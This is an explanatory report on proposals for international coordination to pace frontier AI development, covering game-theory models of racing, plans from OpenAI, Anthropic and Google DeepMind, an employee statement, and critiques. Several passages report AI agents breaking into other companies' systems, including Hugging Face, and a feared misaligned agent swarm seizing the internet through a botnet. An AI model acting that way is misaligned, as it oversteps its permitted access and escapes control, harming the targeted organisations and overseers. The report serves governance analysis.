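# International coordination on advanced AI: proposals for industry to start it, the forms it could take, and the obstacles

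## What would be coordinated, and why no developer wants to slow down alone

International coordination on advanced AI is joint action to limit or align the development of the most capable AI systems, taken by the companies that build them and the states that govern those companies. Only a few companies or laboratories, called frontier developers, build models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta come up most often in the debate. During 2026, senior people at several of these developers said that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could learn to control it, and that no company could solve this problem alone. They are asking for a coordination regime, meaning the rules, bodies and checks by which developers or states limit or align what each of them does.

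The aim is now mostly called pacing, which means deliberately holding capability progress to a rate that safety work and oversight can keep up with. Both slowing and pausing count as pacing, though not everyone who uses the word wants both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them against misuse, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, still calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, and still argues for going slower.

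Part of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of successive, more capable AI systems. In July 2026 Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Code is only a part of research, and in the same month Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, described humans as still firmly in control of the process. But if AI systems came to do most of the work, each generation would shorten the wait for the next. This prospect makes slowing down look more necessary, but it also means that a developer that held back for a few months would lose more ground than it would today.

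### Standards, release and pace

Developers could agree on how carefully they work, what they let customers use, or how fast they develop AI. Proposals often fail to distinguish these, and an agreement on one may have very little effect on the others.

Safety standards govern how carefully a developer works, including which tests a model must pass, how well the company protects it from theft, and whether outsiders may examine the training process. Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's, is mainly a proposal for this kind of standard, though he also sees them as the way to verify any promise about the pace of development. Meeting a standard takes time and money, which slows a developer somewhat, but it sets no upper limit on what the developer may build.

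Release controls determine who may use a finished model, and when. Fortune (2026) describes two cases in which US government controls held models back. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Such limits can keep a dangerous tool from the public, but they still let the developer use the model internally. This is a large gap where models help to build their successors, since the developer may use a model withheld from customers to build the next one.

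Pace is the rate at which capabilities grow, whether or not anyone sells the result. An agreement on pace might cap training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), restrict how much research AI systems do without supervision, or pause specified work. Amodei's November outline for legislation lists testing and auditing as one principle and speed limits against full recursive self-improvement as another. Separating them is sensible because a company could pass every test and still move too fast for the people who write the tests to keep up.

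What an agreement can achieve also depends on who the parties are. State legislators called for an agreement between companies in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, which urged all frontier laboratories to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Companies can act quickly, but they have little power over a member that cheats, and competition law may stand in the way. Amodei says that some forms of coordination on pace are legally challenging and will need government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text of September 2026, is an agreement between companies and a state. A state can also compel developers on its own territory, but not those abroad. The hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in the same month is an agreement between states, and no court has authority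 over the parties. A full regime would probably need all of these layers. Amodei's plan has steps for companies, for democratic countries and for the world, which he says need not come strictly in that order.

### A race between two developers

Nearly all of these proposals start from the premise that competition is the obstacle. In the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading companies said that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard. This can be true even when all the companies would like to go slower, as a small example shows.

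Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race, where racing means developing faster than they would choose to if rivals also held back. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is overall for each developer, with A's first. For now, only their order matters.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to slow down, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its own choice alone. Promises to slow down do not help, because a party that believes the other's promise still gets more by breaking its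 own.

Now suppose a developer that races alone loses 2, either because somebody penalises it or because its haste leads to an accident that harms it. Racing alone then brings 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from slowing together, so A wants to slow if B is sure to. If B races, A still prefers racing (1) to slowing (0). Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will slow. Slowing gives A an average of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least one half.

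This is an assurance problem, a situation in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. There are now two equilibria, one with both slowing and one with both racing, and which of them comes about depends on what each expects of the other. Axios describes the laboratories' position as the classic prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues instead that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work) is so dangerous for whoever runs it that each side would rather hold back if the other did. The disagreement is about the payoff for racing alone, which is 4 if a lone racer would mostly win and 2 or less if it would mostly bring disaster on itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, has a payoff table with the same 4 and 0 for racing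 alone and the same 1 each for racing together.

The loss can come from a penalty instead of an accident. Suppose the two developers have agreed to slow down, and a developer that cheats is detected with probability q and then loses F. Cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement brings 4 − qF on average, compared with 3 for keeping it, so cheating is the worse choice when qF exceeds 1. If the penalty is 2, cheating has to be detected more than half the time to meet that condition, but if the penalty is 10, more than one time in ten is enough. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for weak inspection, though it has no effect if cheating is never detected.

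Even above this threshold, developers may still need to trust each other. If a party that races is penalized only when the other keeps the bargain, much as under a private pact that lapses at the first breach, slowing is the better choice only when p is at least 1/(qF). Each developer must then think the other at least 50% likely to keep the bargain at qF = 2, and at least 25% likely at qF = 4. If every party that races is penalized regardless of what the other does, much as under a law enforced by a regulator, slowing is best for any p once qF exceeds 1. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result with a more elaborate model of firms that share a risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, the firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they cannot monitor one another well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that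 another will give way first.

### More competitors, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work draws on, with any number of teams and any degree of caution. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

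In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, where μ is the importance of skill. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the reduction also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises when skill matters more.

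Armstrong and colleagues then assume that each team knows its own capability, and after that, that every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. At full enmity (e = 1) and with μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

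Adding teams raises the risk in every column here, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk. At μ = 10, it falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

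Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model is always lowest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the second team, so it takes few in a close race. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on other conditions, and public knowledge can be safer when enmity and μ are both low. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that lack this knowledge entirely and μ = 2, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

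This is not an argument against openness between developers in general. The model deals with knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas the qF condition requires knowledge of whether a rival is keeping its word. An inspector could in principle certify that a company runs its safety tests without disclosing how good its unreleased models are. Such secrecy is much harder to maintain under an agreement on pace, because the inspector has to measure capability itself. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

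Their model also limits how much a competitor can fear a disaster, because a disaster has a value of 0, the lowest possible, and losing at full enmity has the same value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit in a model of two states. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of the technology, and the harm from that catastrophe may exceed the value of winning. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if they put the harm below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each wants to pause if the other does, which is the assurance problem again. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. With more uncertainty about whether the technology is possible, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8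 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, there are also conditions under which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it has a chance to win.

These numbers deserve some caution because the work is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% is also a judgement drawn from surveys that asked about different outcomes. When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still goes on to win safely, so the pause is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. Still, the model shows that rivals are not bound to race, because the same two parties can be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem depending on how much they fear the technology.

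There is little evidence on whether people behave as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices built up a risk of a setback for the player who won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The preregistered prediction was that a higher maximum would make players more careful, but the study found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round.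 Falling behind also made unsafe play more likely, and being ahead made it less likely. These results fit the assurance problem rather well, but the setback in the experiment affected only the player who took the risk, and the players were not running companies.

### What would make cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would have to change for companies to choose differently. They focus more on standards than on pace. In their account, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it may still compete in every other respect. But their reasoning also applies to slowing down. They use a general version of the table above, in which a party cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given the chance p that the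 other party cooperates. Five factors favor cooperation. High trust raises p, and the other four change the payoffs so that a lower p is enough.

The table below applies these four to the assurance problem, where slowing down required p to be at least one half. The examples from other industries come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the research paper.

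| Factor | Change in the payoffs | p now needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both slow: 3 becomes 4 | 1/3 | Fraud and risk staff from rival firms exchange methods |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone: 0 becomes ½ | 1/3 | Lead-free solder: a maker that keeps using lead cannot sell in the EU, so it does the others no harm |
| Low advantage | Racing alone: 2 becomes 1 | 1/3 | USB connectors: a deviant plug fits few devices |
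| Shared downside | Both race: 1 becomes ½ | 1/3 | US nuclear operators founded a private regulator after the Three Mile Island accident |

The solder and USB cases are only partly encouraging. A company that departs from those standards loses market access or ends up with incompatible products, even if nobody is checking for violations. An AI developer that moves too fast faces no comparable penalty, and if anything its customers reward it. The nuclear case is a closer comparison, but the operators came together only after an accident.

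Askell and colleagues add that visibly relying on another company gives that company more reason to be reliable, and visibly withdrawing trust gives it less. They also think that a single round of play is too pessimistic a model, since real companies meet repeatedly. The payoffs in the first table support this. Suppose a company that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later period, because the other side never slows for it again, while honesty would have earned it 3 each period. Slowing is the better choice as long as the next period counts for at least a third as much as the present one. If cheating stays hidden for three periods before the other side reacts, that threshold rises to about 0.7.

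Recursive self-improvement threatens this mechanism. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. A developer that expected a lead of a few months to decide the outcome would have little reason to care about its reputation afterward.

### What the models leave out

Slowing down is a matter of degree, and in practice nobody can tell from a rival's conduct whether it has slowed. Askell and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their analysis, along with the assumption that companies defect on purpose. A company may simply fail to foresee the consequences of underinvesting in safety. They also assume that being first is an advantage. Research on other industries suggests that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. If that held for AI, the 4 in the table would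 be too high and the race would be less fierce than its participants believe.

Companies and states are also made up of people with different aims. Roussel and colleagues mention the games within a country, such as elections, and firms have equivalents among their investors, staff and founders. Amodei says that recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices and that rivals then adopt the same practices to compete for them. The payoffs leave out this incentive for caution, though he is describing his own company and the claim is hard to check. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some training by itself after its agents had broken into other companies' systems in July 2026, which suggests that a company can slow down alone when the pause is short and the danger comes from its own systems.

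The number of players can change. Two developers that fully trust each other may still race if they expect a third to overtake them. US laboratories and officials fear that China will do this, as its open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) are catching up. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when somebody wins, but the loser may carry on and build its own system, with its own chance of disaster.

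Finally, the payoffs include only what the developers themselves gain and lose. Two firms that keep their prices high together have the same payoffs as two firms that slow down together, with the same temptation to cheat and the same benefit from trust, but the public is better off when cooperation on prices fails. Askell and colleagues make this comparison, and argue that the case for cooperation rests on harms to outsiders that competition makes worse. Because a safety pact and a cartel can have the same game structure, telling them apart requires knowing what the parties have agreed to do and who is harmed if they don't do it.

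## What developers have proposed since 2023

Most of the detailed proposals for coordinating frontier AI come from people who run or work for the companies that build it. They largely agree that the race is dangerous but disagree about who should move first and how much force the rules should have. In several proposals, it is unclear whether slowing down is part of the plan or only a power that a later institution might use.

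### A yearly limit on growth

*Governance of superintelligence*, an early proposal that OpenAI published in May 2023, calls for some coordination among the leading development efforts. Its writers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggest two ways to achieve this. Major governments could set up a project that many of the existing efforts would join, or the parties could agree to limit growth in capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. The three also expect the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. This authority would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects well below the threshold would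 need neither licenses nor audits.

Under this plan, companies would begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then put such rules into effect. This sequence applies only to the agency's requirements. The yearly limit on growth is a separate idea, and Altman and his colleagues wanted a new organization with real power to back it. The post is therefore weak support for the view that companies could agree on a slowdown among themselves, with states following later.

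Altman and his colleagues did not specify a unit for measuring growth, and the choice would matter a great deal. One option is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that this length doubles about every four months, down from every seven. At the newer rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older one. A limit that restored the older rate would cut the yearly multiple by more than half, but progress would still be very fast. A developer could also comply with such a limit while making large gains in abilities that the measure does not cover.

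The three rejected a complete halt to developing superintelligence. They thought a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail, and they expected enormous benefits from superintelligence. They also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for such systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

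### Slowing as an option, and as an offer

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman was still using the nuclear comparison and proposed a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. In May, the press reported that OpenAI favored a US-led body with China as a member. On June 8, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a company plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which also circulated as *Built to benefit everyone*. The plan says there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of the organization's goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's ability to cope can keep up.

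Altman and Pachocki do not say when slowing would be needed or who would decide, and they leave out the voluntary first step by companies that OpenAI described in 2023. Their first goal for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher, and they believe that AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argue that alignment depends on this automation because researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes in order to make fast progress. They may well be right, but this means that OpenAI has a target date for accelerating its research, while any slowdown would depend on an organization that does not exist.

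Anthropic came closer to making a promise in the same month. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for the Anthropic Institute, begin with evidence that Claude already speeds up the company's research. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Its average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark warn against reading these figures as real-world training speedups. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, but Favaro and Clark think AI development will probably become substantially automated under human direction. They also take seriously the further possibility that AI systems will build their own successors.

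Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if developers had a way to verify one another's conduct worldwide, and if the others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Neither condition currently holds. This is an assurance problem, in which verification would give each developer confidence that the others were also holding back. By writing "we expect that we would", Anthropic also predicts its conduct without committing to it.

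Favaro and Clark add that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they do not propose answers. They concede that one laboratory could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change who leads. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". His suspicion is reasonable, since a conditional offer requires nothing of the laboratory making it until somebody meets the conditions. Still, the offer is fairly definite, so rivals and governments can test it, which they cannot do with OpenAI's plan of the same month.

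### Three regulators to copy

By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation, all within about five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) sorts the plans by the existing regulator each man has in mind. Anthropic's Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. His proposed federal agency could block model releases from its first day, with no voluntary phase. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that went in only four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

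Altman's proposal, published in the *Financial Times* on July 1, is international from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules. Governments and independent technical experts would have seats, and he hoped the forum would guard against the commercial pressures behind "unsafe racing". The forum would have power because a country that wanted the best American models would have to accept its standards. This could work well with states that have no frontier developer, but it looks weaker against China, which has its own models. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, advised the G7 countries to accept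 the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has given the fullest account of how voluntary rules would become law. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed on July 14 that the United States set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates brokerage firms under federal oversight. Industry would pay for most of it, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks and thresholds, and any organization whose model met them would count as a frontier laboratory, whatever its country and whether its models were open or closed, while all other organizations would be exempt.

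At first these laboratories would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every quarter and would eventually write some of its own in secret, so that companies could not tailor their models to them. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

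Nearly all of this applies to the release of models, so it does not restrict how developers use them internally. Hassabis addresses the pace of development only when he says the body could tighten its rules if the danger required it, up to coordinating a slowdown among the frontier laboratories. He does not say who would judge this necessary or on what evidence. A Chinese laboratory with no American customers would have little reason to comply, though he hopes the American effort will lead other countries to agree on shared standards.

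### What the employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that grew to 1,386 signatures. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not say who should slow down, when, or by how much. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the statement as a request to prepare mechanisms for later use, not a call to change the pace now.

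The modest wording probably helps explain why such senior people could sign. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In their personal comments, however, the signatories want different things. Leo Gao wants developers to coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government gets involved, which departs from the order in the statement he signed. Sutskever writes that the effort works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Two companies could start on Schulman's proposal by meeting, but in Sutskever's view that meeting would achieve little until other countries took part.

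The statement assumes that the US government will lead, and one signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, considers a US-supported effort essential to the liberties of the free world. But a government that leads also has to address the long-standing concern that a pause would give China an advantage. Fortune reports that some experts would address it with an arrangement similar to nuclear arms control, in which both sides accept limits and verification.

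### September: voluntary standards and Amodei's three steps

On September 9, OpenAI returned to the idea of companies going first. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, announces that the company will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026). He wants these standards to complement a mandatory national law, and until Congress passes one, he backs state legislation, including four California bills. The voluntary effort would start with developers monitoring their models, including during internal use, for behavior that violates human intentions. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards work.

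Lehane is firmer about slowing development than Altman and Pachocki were in June. He wants shared safety bars to determine when development slows or stops, and he thinks developers should meet those bars even if that means slowing the growth of capabilities. But he asks governments to set them, so companies acting without government would mainly start a safety standard. Although Lehane wants "everything" on the table, he offers no voluntary limit on pace.

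Amodei published his own plan three days later. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the failures that matter. In his view, today's models are worth studying, and an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He changed his mind because of the speed at which AI now helps to build AI and the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

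Amodei's first step is for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and he wants governments to require other developers to match it.

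In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) lists capability thresholds and computing budgets as possible limits. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver to allow such agreements, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating all US frontier companies would be most effective, since it also covers those that refuse to cooperate. Because laws take time, he also says that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that companies act first and countries second, whereas Amodei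 wants both to start now and considers voluntary action the weaker route.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition for a deal with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the intermediate levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and protect its models better against theft, so that a slowdown does not let China pull ahead.

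Altman agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, also endorsed the call. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit what companies release without controlling the pace of development.

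Anthropic's current view of a pause is also unclear. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that the company expected to pause or slow if others verifiably did. In November, Amodei rejected a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The June and November positions are compatible if Anthropic would accept a short pause and Amodei objects to a long one, but neither text specifies the longest acceptable pause.

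### Doubts about the need and the motive

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join the others. According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, he implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Like OpenAI's pause after the July attack, the delay applied only to the company's own product, so it does not address the employees' worry about competitive pressure. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement.

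Il Foglio, an Italian newspaper, also doubts the need for a global agreement on pace, though it accepts that the July attack exposed a real problem. It recommends narrower remedies, such as certified containment of test environments, quick incident reporting and full civil liability for negligent releases. These would deal well with agents that escape from a badly configured test but would do much less about recursive self-improvement, Amodei's other concern.

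Other critics think the proposals serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and he calls the present unregulated race a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, in which burdensome rules would crush new companies and favor Anthropic and other established ones. Axios notes that, even without any bad intent, startups would find a complicated certification process much harder than frontier developers would, because frontier developers already have the lawyers and security staff for it. Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response,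 The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Whether the cartel charge holds depends partly on how an agreement is designed. Suppose the leading developer is twice as capable as its nearest rival on some measure, and both double every year. If an agreement slows both to 50% growth a year, the leader stays twice as capable for as long as the agreement lasts. If it slows only the leader, the rival keeps doubling, and after two years the leader is only about 1.1 times as capable. OpenAI's 2023 wording, which limits growth "at the frontier", fits the second design better. Amodei's second step, a common limit for all frontier companies, is closer to the first. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, so critics are right to look closely at this part of his plan.

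Il Foglio finds the embedded evaluators credible because Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and freedom of management to have them. The second and third steps are weaker evidence of the company's sincerity because they also bind competitors, but they are not evidence of bad faith. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that honestly wanted to slow down would insist that its rivals do so too, so it would make the same demands as a company that wanted protection from them.

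The companies have replied to some of these criticisms. Lehane says the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and Hassabis would likewise exempt models below the frontier. These exemptions would protect small developers, but not a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would then have to meet every requirement at once. Lehane also says public standards would reduce the concentration of power, since frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. Amodei replied in November to those who distrust self-regulation, saying that nobody should trust it "as a complete solution". He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from liability for the harm they cause.

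The New Indian Express also objects to Amodei's approach to China, since he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist sees this as the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the columnist's reading, it ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, which cutting off its chips does not achieve. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may justify some slowing by American companies, but his third step requires Beijing to have a reason to slow down too, and his answer doesn't provide one.

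### Where the proposals agree and differ

All the proposals with detailed rules focus on the most capable systems and leave smaller developers alone. None relies on companies permanently, and most give governments or an international body the final say. The proposals differ more on the points in the table below, where "trigger" means whatever would cause developers to slow down.

| Proposal | Who leads | China's place | Trigger for slowing | Legal force |
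|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Companies, then countries, then an international authority | Not named, but the authority covers every effort above a threshold | Growth above an agreed yearly rate | Voluntary at first, later international inspection |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Several frontier laboratories together | Not named, but laboratories in several countries must join | Left open, to be fixed in advance | A conditional expectation |
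| Altman, June and July 2026 | An international body, under US leadership in the July version | A member, according to reports in May | "When needed" | Access to models in return for compliance |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A US standards body that industry funds | Chinese frontier models would face the same tests | A judgment that it is necessary | Voluntary review, then a condition of entry to the US market |
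| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government, in support of an international effort | Not named | None, since the tools come first | A request |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Companies, alongside Congress and the states | Not named, but standards should be compatible across borders | Failure to meet shared safety bars | Voluntary standards and mandatory US law |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Anthropic on evaluators, then companies and governments in democracies | Talks at four levels, with export controls kept in place | Capabilities that outrun safety work | Voluntary standards while laws are pending, with an antitrust waiver |

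## Should industry go first? The argument and its precedents

Lehane and Amodei both want companies to start on voluntary standards before governments require them. Neither sets out the reasoning step by step, but it rests on five premises:

1. Companies can act faster than states.
2. They hold the technical knowledge that good rules need.
3. So few of them matter that they could reach an agreement.
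4. Public authorities can later adopt what the companies build.
5. Until then, the companies will bind themselves tightly enough to make a difference.

The first four explain why an early start would be useful. But if companies will not bind themselves, they can meet all the others and produce little more than documents.

### How well the premises hold

Support for the claim about speed is easy to find, even among people who distrust the industry. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, write that AI advances faster than governments can legislate, regulators can hire staff or courts can assign responsibility. They want an international agency, not a company pact. But some governments have acted. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is already in force and carries penalties. Industries can be slow too. American nuclear utilities set up a joint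 safety body nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, but American chemical companies took almost five years to respond to the Bhopal disaster of December 1984. Companies can also drop a rule as quickly as they adopt it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the AI laboratories' commitments on this ground, because the laboratories revise them on their own and no outside body can demand a justification.

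The companies know more about advanced AI than governments do, but this advantage is not permanent. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities, but it lacks access to the models, the newest methods and the developers' talent. Khan argues that it could acquire these and test models by itself, so writing the tests with the companies would save time but isn't necessary. The companies have less to offer on recursive self-improvement, because there is no agreed method for measuring it. Relying on their expertise also carries a risk, because a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from those who understand the technology best, who in this case would be the companies it oversees.

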